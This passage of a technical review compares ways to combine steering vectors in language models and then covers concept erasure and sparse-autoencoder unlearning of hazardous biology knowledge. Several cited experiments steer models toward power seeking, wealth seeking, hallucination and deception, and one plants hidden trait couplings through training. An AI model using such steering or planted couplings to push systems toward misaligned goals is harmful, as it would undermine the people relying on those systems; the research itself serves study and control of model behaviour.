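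Here too, the strengths had to be chosen carefully. The best fixed strength was 1 for language and informality but 1.5 for unsafe replies. At a strength of 4, the Italian vector on its own produced nonsense made up of Italian words. Scalena and colleagues measured perplexity only on prompts for which the examples had produced both properties, so their fluency figures may leave out the harder cases.

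The third study is the most awkward for the idea that vectors must stay apart. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, summed two vectors at one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat, the same model in which merging had largely failed. They had trained each vector by optimisation instead of averaging recorded activations. One sum combined power seeking with wealth seeking. The other combined hallucination with a willingness to accept less helpful, harmless and honest goals. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 4 for each behaviour:

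| Behaviour | No steering | Its own vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting worse goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Adding the second vector to the first strengthened all four behaviours. The vectors could be amplifying each other, or their effects could simply add. If the wealth vector alone raises the power-seeking score by 0.29, the interaction term for power seeking is zero. That is quite possible for two such similar traits, but Cao and colleagues don't report the power-seeking score for the wealth vector alone. They also tested general knowledge only with single vectors, which barely changed the model's accuracy; the summed vectors may have reduced it more.

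So merging at one layer can work, at least for two vectors. Van der Weij and colleagues used more vectors, made them differently and targeted less closely related behaviours, and any of these differences could explain their worse result.

### Two film directors in one vector

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, chose two vectors that they expected to have opposing effects. They made one from passages about Steven Spielberg's films, with their hopeful resolutions, and the other from passages about Martin Scorsese's, with their violence and moral decay. They mixed the two in various proportions and added the mixture at layers 20 to 38 of a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters. The model then wrote 50 short scenes for each mixture and strength.

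The two vectors had opposite meanings, but their cosine similarity was +0.29 at layer 28, perhaps because both contain whatever separates film scenes from other stories. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two vectors point away from each other.

Its main finding is that the Spielberg vector dominated when mixed with the Scorsese vector. A style classifier gave a probability of almost 100% for Spielberg when the mixture was half Scorsese, and 97% when it was three-quarters Scorsese. But the probability for Spielberg was still 49% with the Scorsese vector alone. The Scorsese vector had a weak effect even by itself, so its weak effect in mixtures may not be due to interference. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that training had already biased the model towards optimistic stories. Generating scenes without steering would have been a simple test of this, but the lowest strength in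 their experiment was 0.5.

The moral tone of the scenes didn't follow the proportions of the mixture either. At strength 1, on a scale from −1 (dark) to +1 (hopeful), a mixture with only a quarter Scorsese had the darkest average, −0.38, while pure Scorsese scored about zero. A separate breakdown in the same paper casts doubt on this measure, because it gives pure Scorsese the most negative moral content. At strength 1.5, every mixture scored about zero with almost no variation, which Sahoo and Shenk take as a sign that steering had changed the text too much for the classifier to measure its tone.

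At high strengths, some mixtures also looked more fluent than either director alone. Perplexity reached about 28 for pure Spielberg and 20 for pure Scorsese, but stayed at 8 or 9 for mixtures with a quarter or a half Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk point out that an equal mixture is only 0.80 times as long as either vector, so it disturbs the model less. This probably explains some of the difference. However, the same mixtures produced incoherent text, with run-on sentences averaging 280 to 305 tokens despite a stated cap of 200 tokens per scene. Low perplexity is poor evidence of quality here because repetitive text is easy to predict.

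### Same layer or different layers

Steering vectors added at different layers soon combine in the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream without clearing it, so a vector added at layer 11 is usually still present at layer 15, along with whatever the layers in between have computed from it. By then the stream contains something close to the sum that the engineer wanted to avoid, although the earlier layers process fewer vectors at once.

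Researchers disagree about whether spreading vectors across layers helps. Van der Weij and colleagues thought that it disturbs each behaviour's activation pattern less. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, argue that it causes more disruption. They tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic by adding a vector for each trait at its own layer. They had made each vector from unsteered activations, so once the first vector is active, the second is added to activations unlike those it came from and may no longer point towards its trait. They report that the text became incoherent before the traits had changed much, so they left this method out of their main comparison. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also warns that vectors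 at different layers can compound the disruption, though it accepts the older finding that merging them into one works less well.

Ghasemi and colleagues found that different personality vectors were longest at different layers. When the vectors are merged by a plain sum, the choice of layer can therefore determine which trait dominates.

The most direct comparison comes from Subbiah and colleagues, who stacked writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one method they applied each vector at its own layer, with the strength that had worked best for it alone. In another they scaled the vectors to equal length and added their mean at a single layer. With two styles, the average scores out of 100 were:

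| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean at layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Mean at layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

In both models, steering at a single layer produced far more coherent text than steering at separate layers. In Qwen, using the mean vector at layer 20 also expressed the styles more strongly. In Llama, steering at separate layers expressed them slightly more strongly but made the text much less coherent.

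But the two methods also differ in steering strength. For two styles, the mean applies each vector at about the typical length of a steering vector in that layer. With different layers, each vector keeps its full tuned strength, which could be around five times its natural length. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector alone to express its style as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Many vectors may therefore have already been close to that limit, so adding a second at full strength could push coherence below it. The low coherence when vectors are spread across layers may come from too much total steering and have little to do with the layers themselves.

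Separating the two causes requires applying the same behaviours at the same effective strengths, once at a single layer and once across several, and none of these studies does this. Van der Weij and colleagues came closest, since their unscaled sum and the version spread across layers at strength 1 both use each vector at its natural length. Spreading looked better in that comparison, but the study covered one model and five behaviours, one of which didn't respond to steering at all, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

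### How many vectors

All of these experiments combined only a few behaviours. Those on instructions, on language with safety or formality, on summed pairs and on film directors each combined two. Kang and colleagues and Hoppe and colleagues combined up to three, Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four, and the 2024 experiment, still the largest of them, combined five. According to *SYNC* (2026), plain summation limits how many vectors one can safely combine because it moves the activations by such a large distance. The same paper describes BILLY, a method that averages persona vectors at one layer to avoid this.

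Averaging keeps the text readable partly by steering less. When Subbiah and colleagues averaged vectors for four styles instead of two in summaries and emails, the text became more coherent but the styles became weaker. They suggest raising the overall strength as vectors are added, which means retuning it for each number of vectors. Their other methods made the text incoherent, including one that averaged vectors at their individually tuned strengths if they shared a layer. With four styles, most methods either failed to express them or scored below zero on a scale from −2 to 2.

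Of these experiments, only this one tracks quality as vectors are added. It stops at four vectors and measures coherence rather than skills such as reasoning or coding. It doesn't show whether ten vectors at a fixed strength would do ten times the damage of one, or much more.

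## Methods that make steering vectors compatible

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain sum of steering vectors. All of those below leave the language model's own weights frozen, but they differ in how much training a new behaviour takes:

| Method | What needs training | Most behaviours combined in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traits to a level, with orthogonalised vectors | Nothing | 3 |
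| ORBIT, a joint rotation | Nothing | 5 |
| MAT-Steer | The vectors and a gate for each | 5 |
| K-Steering | A classifier | 3 |
| Steering tokens | A token per behaviour, plus one that joins them | 4 |

### Setting each trait to a chosen level

Plain addition pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, from October 2026, instead moves each activation until it reaches a chosen level. Let ā be the mean activation of texts that show a trait, b̄ the mean of texts that don't, and u the unit vector pointing from b̄ to ā. For a target level α between −1 and +1, the method computes

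t(α) = ½(1 + α) ā + ½(1 − α) b̄

x ← x + (u · (t(α) − x)) u.

Suppose the target value along u is 3, and two activations have values of 1 and 4. Setting both to the target raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1, whereas adding 2u to both would give 3 and 6.

The researchers first find the range of strengths over which the model responds. For power seeking in Llama 2-7B-Chat, the effect levelled off below a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at 0.5, so they relabelled these end points −1 and +1.

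Setting one trait can disturb another if their directions overlap. To prevent this, the method gives each trait its own coordinate. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k unit steering vectors, Q an orthonormal basis for their span, and V = QᵀU. Then

z = V⁻¹Qᵀx and x = r + QVz,

where r is the part of x outside the span. The engineer overwrites the entries of z and maps the result back. Changing one entry leaves the others alone, so the order no longer matters. The map breaks down if one steering vector is a combination of the others, because V then has no inverse.

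The vectors are orthogonal only in these new coordinates, and later layers still receive x. For example, the vectors for power seeking and coordination with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87. With coordinates of 1 and −1, the activation contains u₁ − u₂, whose projection onto u₁ is only 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. Whether the model then acts as if one trait were high and the other low depends on how its later layers use the activation.

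Orthogonalising this way should also make no difference to plain addition, because raising coordinate j by δ and mapping back adds exactly δuⱼ to the activation, the same as adding the original vector. But when the vectors for warmth and against sycophancy were applied together in the paper, the share of warm answers was 30.0% with plain addition, 42.0% with orthogonalised addition and 43.0% with orthogonalised setting. The sycophancy rate stayed the same. The published formulas don't explain the gap between the two kinds of addition, so it may come from step sizes or another implementation detail. All three warmth figures are well below the unsteered model's.

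The researchers then varied the strength of a second trait and measured how much the score for the first one moved. These are the average standard deviations, in raw answer scores:

| Method | Ten pairings with high overlap | Wealth seeking, as short-sightedness varies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Levels, measured trait set first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Levels, measured trait set last | 0.36 | 0.21 |
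| Levels, orthogonalised | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The vectors for wealth seeking and short-sightedness were already nearly orthogonal, so orthogonalising them changed little. The variation still fell by 61%, compared with 45% for the overlapping pairs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from setting the activation's level along each vector instead of adding the vector.

A test with three traits in Llama 3.1 8B supports this reading. The researchers steered towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias, and counted how often the model preferred the desired answer:

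| Method | Bias (BBQ) | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Plain addition, calibrated range | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Levels | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Levels, orthogonalised | 69.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Setting levels helped on all three tests, but also orthogonalising the vectors removed part of the gain. The main results include no scores for fluency or general ability, so it is unclear whether this control harms either.

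### Orthogonal directions can still act on the same behaviour

A more basic objection to orthogonalising is that removing the overlap between two vectors at one layer doesn't guarantee that they affect different behaviours, because later layers transform their input.

An extreme case comes from Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Adding a vector of length 7 at layer 8 made the model answer in Python code. Gradient descent then produced further vectors, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones and optimized to change the activations at layer 16 in nearly the same way. More than 800 of them made the model write code, even in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

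The vectors might all share a component along one true "code" direction, but it would have to be tiny, because the squared cosines between any single direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the typical cosine is at most 0.035. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, so each would push the activation by only about 0.7 along the shared direction. Either that small push is enough to produce the behaviour, or the later layers turn many different inputs into the same behaviour.

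The search was designed to find orthogonal vectors that produce the same behaviour, and they had to be unusually long. When some of them were only as long as the original vector, the model stopped writing code. The result shows that such vectors exist, but it is weak evidence of how often two ordinary steering vectors share a behaviour.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to normal use. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters who each had two habits. One character, Quanquer, is fascinated by quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. The model still showed almost no sign of either habit after this training. They then made a steering vector for the first habit, added it at one layer, and checked whether the second habit appeared.

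It did, for all three characters. In the same model without the documents, it never appeared. To find out whether overlap was responsible, Hahm and colleagues made a vector w for the second habit and removed its direction from v:

v ← v − (v · w / |w|²) w.

The new v is orthogonal to w at the layer where it acts. It still produced the first habit in every answer at its best settings, and the second habit persisted:

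| Steered habit | Habit that also appeared | Original vector | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum computing | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Urging users to give up friends | 70% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from ten answers, and the last two columns differ by at most one answer. Each is also the highest rate over 32 layers and several strengths, which biases it upward. The data are therefore not enough to determine whether the removal slightly weakened the side effect, but they make it unlikely that overlap between v and w was the main cause.

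Near-zero cosines between steering vectors therefore don't show that the vectors are safe to stack. To learn whether a vector changes another behaviour, one has to apply it and measure that behaviour. However, Hahm and colleagues planted these couplings on purpose, and couplings from ordinary training may be weaker. They also removed only one direction for the second habit, and a model may have many. Projecting w out of the activations at every later layer would be a stronger test, because it would also block the second habit if those layers rebuilt it along w.

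### One rotation for several traits

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, also needs no training. For each trait it takes the unit steering vector bₖ and a second axis, the main direction in which the contrastive pairs differ from their average. It then builds an orthonormal basis E for all these axes together, so that the traits share one subspace. At each token it computes

gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ)

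r = Σ gₖbₖ and t = r / |r|

h ← |EEᵀh| t + (h − EEᵀh).

The gate gₖ is zero if the activation already points towards trait k, and it grows as the activation points further away. The last line rotates the part of h inside the subspace towards t without changing its length. If every gate is zero, the token's activation does not change.

Suppose two traits are orthogonal, and the activation has components of −3 and −4 along them and no other component in the subspace. The gates are 3 and 4, so the new components are +3 and +4. The length stays at 5, which avoids the growth that makes summed vectors displace the original content. But if the components start at 3 and −4, only the second gate is nonzero. According to the published pseudocode, the components then become 0 and 5, so the rotation removes a trait that the token already had. Ghasemi and colleagues write that the rotation can be restricted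 to the plane of a single trait, which would prevent this when only two traits are involved.

The gate also treats a reading of zero as neutral, which may be wrong because ordinary activations can lean to one side of a trait's direction. The method that sets levels instead places neutral halfway between the two training means.

Rotation barely changes a token's activation when little of its length lies inside the subspace. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, a gated addition of α Σ gₖδₖ after the rotation, where δₖ is the average difference between texts with and without the trait. Ghasemi and colleagues varied the boost's size for pairs of personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B. The judge's average score for the targeted traits was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost at its standard size, so most of the increase came from the boost. Coherence in the same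 three conditions was 92.9, 86.2 and 82.2. Doubling the boost raised the trait score to 4.12 but cut coherence to 56.6.

The main experiments cover three models and up to three traits at once. With three traits, the average scores out of 10 were:

| Model and traits | No steering | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, personality | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personality | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
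| Llama-3.1-8B, personality | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tone | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tone | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tone | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT had a large advantage over plain addition for personality traits such as deception and empathy. For tones such as "casual" and "expert", plain addition did slightly better in two of the three models. In the smallest model, the weakest tone in each set of three fell by 0.99 points on average under either method, even though the average across tones rose. General ability declined only slightly. On six standard tests, the largest drop in Qwen was four points.

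The effect of adding more traits is hard to determine from these scores because the judge apparently gives higher scores when it grades several tones at once. Every tone appears equally often among the combinations of each size, so the unsteered model's average shouldn't depend on the size. But in Llama-3.2-3B it rises from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for sets of three.

With the largest stacks, four and five tones in Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90, compared with 4.64 and 4.58 for plain addition. Ghasemi and colleagues give no unsteered score for these stacks. The unsteered score for three tones was 5.16, so neither method may have improved on the unsteered model.

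### Learned gates

Conditional steering applies a vector only to tokens where it seems necessary, so fewer vectors act on the same token. If five vectors each act on a random 20% of tokens, a token receives one vector on average instead of five, and any given pair acts together on only 4% of tokens. Vectors on different tokens can still affect each other, because attention passes information between tokens.

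MAT-Steer learns its gates. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each trait t a vector θₜ and a gate with weights wₜ and bias bₜ:

Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

a ← a + Σ Gₜ(a) θₜ.

The function σ squeezes the gate's value to between 0 and 1. Afterwards the method shrinks or stretches the result to the activation's original length. Training minimises

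L = M + λ₁ Σ G² + λ₂ Σ |G| + λ₃ Σ cos²(θₜ, θₜ′).

M measures how far the steered activations of undesirable texts are from those of desirable texts, comparing the whole distributions and not just their averages. The first penalty keeps the gates closed on desirable texts. The second, a sparsity penalty, keeps most gates closed on undesirable texts, so only the relevant vectors act. The last pushes the vectors towards orthogonality.

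The orthogonality penalty seems to be the least important part of the method. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the best weights on question-answering tasks and found 0.9 for the two gate penalties and 0.1 for orthogonality. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.9% without steering and 53.8% when they trained with M alone. Adding the orthogonality penalty to M gave 54.4%, while adding the sparsity penalty gave 56.7%. The full method reached 61.9%, or 59.9% without the final rescaling. They didn't report the full method without orthogonality, so we don't know how much the penalty adds when combined with the other parts.

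Steering truthfulness, toxicity and bias together with MAT-Steer raised accuracy on each of the three tests by 8.6 to 12 points. MAT-Steer beat inference-time intervention, an older method that adds vectors with equal strength at every token, by 5 to 9.3 points. In the comparison meant to isolate the benefit of the gates, using them to choose tokens beat steering every token by 3.9, 1.7 and 0.6 points. The paper reports these results for Llama-3.1-8B, but the unsteered scores are identical to those it gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison may mix two models.

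Nguyen and colleagues also combined up to five qualities of a reply, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence. MAT-Steer's lead in win rate over inference-time intervention grew by 9 points as the number of qualities rose from one to four. A win rate only compares two methods, so this lead could grow even if both got worse. They measured fluency by how often an answer was closer to a correct reference than to a wrong one, which reflects correctness more than readability. MAT-Steer scored 46.0% on this measure and inference-time intervention scored 41.6%.

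Adding a new trait means training again, because the orthogonality penalty ties every vector to all the others.

### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering has no fixed vectors at all. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognise tones or debating styles from the activations at one layer. The network gives each trait k a score fₖ(x). For a set T of wanted traits and a set A of unwanted ones, the method computes a loss and takes a step that lowers it:

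L(x) = −(1/|T|) Σ fₖ(x) over T + (1/|A|) Σ fₖ(x) over A

x ← x − α∇L(x).

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the classifier were linear, with fₖ(x) = wₖ · x, this direction would be the same for every activation, and steering towards several traits would mean adding the average of their vectors wₖ. Because the network is nonlinear, the best direction for steering towards "casual and expert" can differ between activations. The method can also take several small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, but each step adds to the computation needed to generate text.

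A K-Steering step can satisfy the classifier without changing the text much. In a blog post about an early version, Luke checked the result with a second classifier at the steered layer of Llama-3.2-3B. For the listed pairs of tones, the average probability of the targets was 0.79 to 1.00 with K-Steering and 0.24 to 0.43 with averaged vectors. When three tones were combined, one sometimes vanished with K-Steering, and one vanished in most combinations with averaged vectors.

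The later paper put the classifier that checked the steering at the final layer, closer to the model's output. In the same model, K-Steering raised the probability of the targeted tones by an average of only 0.17 for pairs and 0.07 for sets of three. The two experiments differ in other ways, but evidently most of the apparent success at the steered layer can fail to reach the output.

Oozeer and colleagues tested three models with up to three traits at a time, chosen from six tones or ten debating styles. K-Steering had a larger effect than averaged vectors in 14 of 15 settings, but its advantage shrank as they added traits. In Mistral-7B, K-Steering raised a single tone by 0.46, compared with 0.24 for that tone's own vector. With three tones, the increases were 0.07 for K-Steering and 0.03 for the averaged vectors. Part of the decline for averaged vectors occurs because averaging dilutes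 each vector.

Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the actual replies, and the results were less favorable. They tested the combinations for which the classifier had measured the biggest differences, and the language model's judgments matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. With three traits, the judgments favored the averaged vectors in three of five cases.

On 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy under K-Steering matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places for every number of tones. Averaged vectors lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The match is encouraging if K-Steering worked on those questions, but it would also occur if the steering was too weak to change any answers.

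### A token that means "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, move the intervention from the activations to the input. They train an artificial token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. Its embedding e_b is the vector that the model receives in place of a real word. Training minimises the difference between the model's output probabilities with a written instruction and with the token:

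KL(P(y | x, instruction) ‖ P(y | x, e_b)).

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the behaviour tokens and train one more token, the composition token, on pairs of behaviours. The model receives the prompt, the first behaviour's token, the composition token and the second behaviour's token, in that order. To keep the composition token from becoming another behaviour token, this stage adds a penalty on the squared cosines between it and the behaviour tokens.

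The researchers used 15 behaviours that a program can check, and held back four of them while training the composition token. They counted a reply as correct only if it satisfied every requirement. For combinations that included at least one held-back behaviour, Qwen3-8B scored:

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
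| Behaviour tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Joined by the model's own word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Joined by the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Composition token and written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The composition token was trained only on pairs of behaviours, but it also improved results with three, which is evidence that it learned something general about combining requests. It did not visibly reduce quality, as correct replies scored 4.9 out of 5, the same as with written instructions.

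The near-zero scores for plain addition are weaker evidence of interference than they seem, because a vector that can't produce an exact word count alone won't produce one when added to others. Radevski and colleagues cite earlier work in which such vectors were much worse than instructions at producing a single checkable behaviour.

Written instructions are a harder baseline, and the tokens don't beat them in every model. On pairs with held-out behaviours, the tokens scored 5 points higher than instructions in Qwen3-8B and 2.6 points higher in the smallest Llama. The two methods scored within a point of each other in four other models, and the tokens were 2.5 points behind in Gemma3-4B. Using both beat instructions alone in all seven models.

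The main weakness of these tokens is their sensitivity to order. With three behaviours in Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed by an average of 25.5 points between the best and worst token orders, compared with 18.1 points for written instructions. With four behaviours in a larger Qwen model, the tokens alone became unstable, while tokens combined with instructions were more stable.

The orthogonality penalty did help here, but it keeps the joining token distinct from the behaviours rather than separating the behaviours from one another. When training started from the embedding of the word "and", the penalty raised accuracy on new pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% in Qwen3-4B. It made no difference on pairs used in training.

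### Which methods have faced the same test

Ghasemi and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards two or three personality traits with four methods, and the same judge graded the replies:

| Method | Score, two traits | Score, three traits | Coherence, two traits | Coherence, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 3.08 | 3.46 | 94.6 | 91.1 |
| Plain addition | 2.04 | 2.00 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
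| K-Steering | 1.58 | 1.67 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| MAT-Steer | 1.51 | 1.78 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| No steering | 1.42 | 1.71 | 97.7 | 97.5 |

ORBIT leads by a large margin, but the setup favours it because it acts twice in every layer of the model, while the other three methods act at a single layer. When Oozeer and colleagues applied plain addition and K-Steering at all layers, most scores rose to about 0.8 out of 1. Of six pairs of debating styles, each method won on two, and they tied on the other two. The most important baseline for ORBIT is therefore plain addition at every layer, with a carefully chosen strength.

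K-Steering may also have performed poorly because its strength was set too low. Ghasemi and colleagues searched for strengths between 1 and 32 in their main experiments. Luke had used about 50 in Llama-3.2-3B and up to 500 in a small Qwen model, although those values depend on details of the early version and may not carry over. In Qwen-2.5-7B, K-Steering left both the single-tone score and coherence almost unchanged from the unsteered model, which suggests weak steering more than interference.

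A second shared test used Llama-3-8B and 500 prompts, with the aim of making replies more helpful, more coherent and shorter. It included MSRS, another trained method, which gives traits a mixture of shared and separate subspaces. GPT-4o graded each quality from 0 to 4. The table gives the unsteered model's average grade and how far each method moved it:

| Quality | No steering | Change with MSRS | Change with MAT-Steer | Change with ORBIT |
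|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.47 | −0.20 | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Coherence | 3.68 | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| Verbosity (lower is better) | 2.71 | +0.01 | +0.19 | −0.20 |

MAT-Steer made the replies longer when it was meant to shorten them, and both trained methods did worse than no steering on helpfulness, coherence and brevity. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that MAT-Steer did better on the same dataset, but only than other methods of adapting the model. ORBIT, run here without its boost, improved coherence and brevity and left helpfulness about the same.

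The remaining methods have no such comparison. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* lists MAT-Steer's results beside its own, but the researchers copied them from the original paper because they couldn't fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code. The unsteered model scored 89.0% on the toxicity test in their experiments and 48.1% in the original, so the two sets of gains aren't comparable. Researchers have compared steering tokens with plain addition and written instructions, but not with any of the other four methods.

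Some traits in the benchmarks are hard to separate. ToneBank, which Oozeer and colleagues released in 2025, includes tones that conflict, such as "concise" and "expert". In TraitFactory, the 2026 collection of personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues used in their tests, most trait vectors barely overlap, but those for deception and dishonesty have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Some entanglement therefore comes from what the words mean, and a method that forced such traits apart would steer towards something unnatural.

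Opposing traits can still be steerable. Ghasemi and colleagues used ORBIT to make Llama-3.2-3B more casual and less expert. The casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence dropped by 10 points. They reported no grades for other tones in that test, so the results don't show whether the model also became less cautious or less empathetic.

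## Removing many concepts or facts from a language model

The steering methods above combined at most five behaviours. Other interventions on language models can target many more concepts or facts at once, but they have different purposes. Linear erasure removes information about a concept from the activations, suppressing sparse autoencoder features blocks knowledge of a topic, and mass editing of weights replaces individual facts, often thousands of them.

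### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

A linear classifier predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's components. Linear erasure changes the activations so that such a classifier can no longer distinguish, for example, nouns from verbs. Unlike steering, erasure aims to leave no usable information about the concept in the activations, so researchers test it first with a classifier rather than by examining generated text.

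*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects out the direction the classifier uses. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so the method trains a new classifier on the projected data and repeats until no classifier predicts the concept better than chance. Because the earlier directions are already gone from the data, each new classifier's direction is orthogonal to them, and later projections don't restore what earlier ones removed. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension.

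Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on the gender associations of word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had, and it disturbed the rest of the vectors less.

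*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear classifier can't do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Training normally minimises a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, so a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation equalled its class mean. If the class means are all the same, the classifier would then give the same output for every input, so it can't beat a constant guess.

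This guarantee covers only the loss, so a linear rule can still classify better than chance. Suppose class A has activations of −1 and 1, class B has −3 and 3, and all four are equally common. Both means are zero, so training a linear classifier yields a constant guess. But the linear rule "B if above 2" is right 75% of the time, and a nonlinear rule that uses only the absolute value is always right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that with equal means, a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other.

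Of all the linear maps with an offset that make the means equal, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average:

x ← x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, P projects onto the space in which the class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues' method removes at most k − 1 dimensions to erase a concept with k classes, because the means of k classes can differ in at most k − 1 dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions, they removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative null-space projection removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable.

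Their proof also implies that stacking erasures of ten two-class concepts should remove at most ten dimensions. If an engineer fits each erasure to activations that the previous ones have already changed, a later erasure can't undo an earlier one, because a linear map keeps equal class means equal. However, after separate erasures of "French" and "formal", a linear classifier may still detect whether exactly one of the two applies. Erasing every combination of ten two-class concepts could remove up to 1,023 dimensions.

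Because later layers can rebuild an erased concept, Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the cleaned activations on, fitted it at the second layer, and so on through the whole model. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text after they erased parts of speech this way, and after they erased equally many random directions:

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE at every layer |
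|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

The largest Pythia model ended up with a loss above 2.66, which is the loss on the Pythia data from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without any context.

The number of dimensions erased is a poor guide to the damage. Erasing fewer than 20 of the 4,096 dimensions at each layer more than doubled the loss of LLaMA 7B, while erasing random directions didn't measurably raise it. Much of the increase may come from losing the concept itself, since it is hard to predict the next word without knowing parts of speech. The damage also depends on the method. SAL, an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the same model's loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues want to see tests on much narrower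 concepts. Their 18 classes all belong to one broad concept, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of erasing 18 unrelated concepts.

### Suppressing many sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Some features respond to a recognisable topic. To suppress a set of them, an engineer replaces the value fᵢ of each one with a negative number −c, but only where the feature is active:

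h ← h − Σ (fᵢ + c) dᵢ, summed over the chosen features with fᵢ > 0,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this intervention has a gate built in, so a text about geography should pass through almost unchanged.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as viral vectors and bioterrorism. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for the older model. They measured side effects by the increase in prediction loss on web text and by accuracy on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer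 science and ageing.

The first experiment changed a single feature that responds to text about natural selection. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a question about resistant bacteria in bats. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer with over 99% confidence, while the loss on other text hardly rose. The switch occurred in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices.

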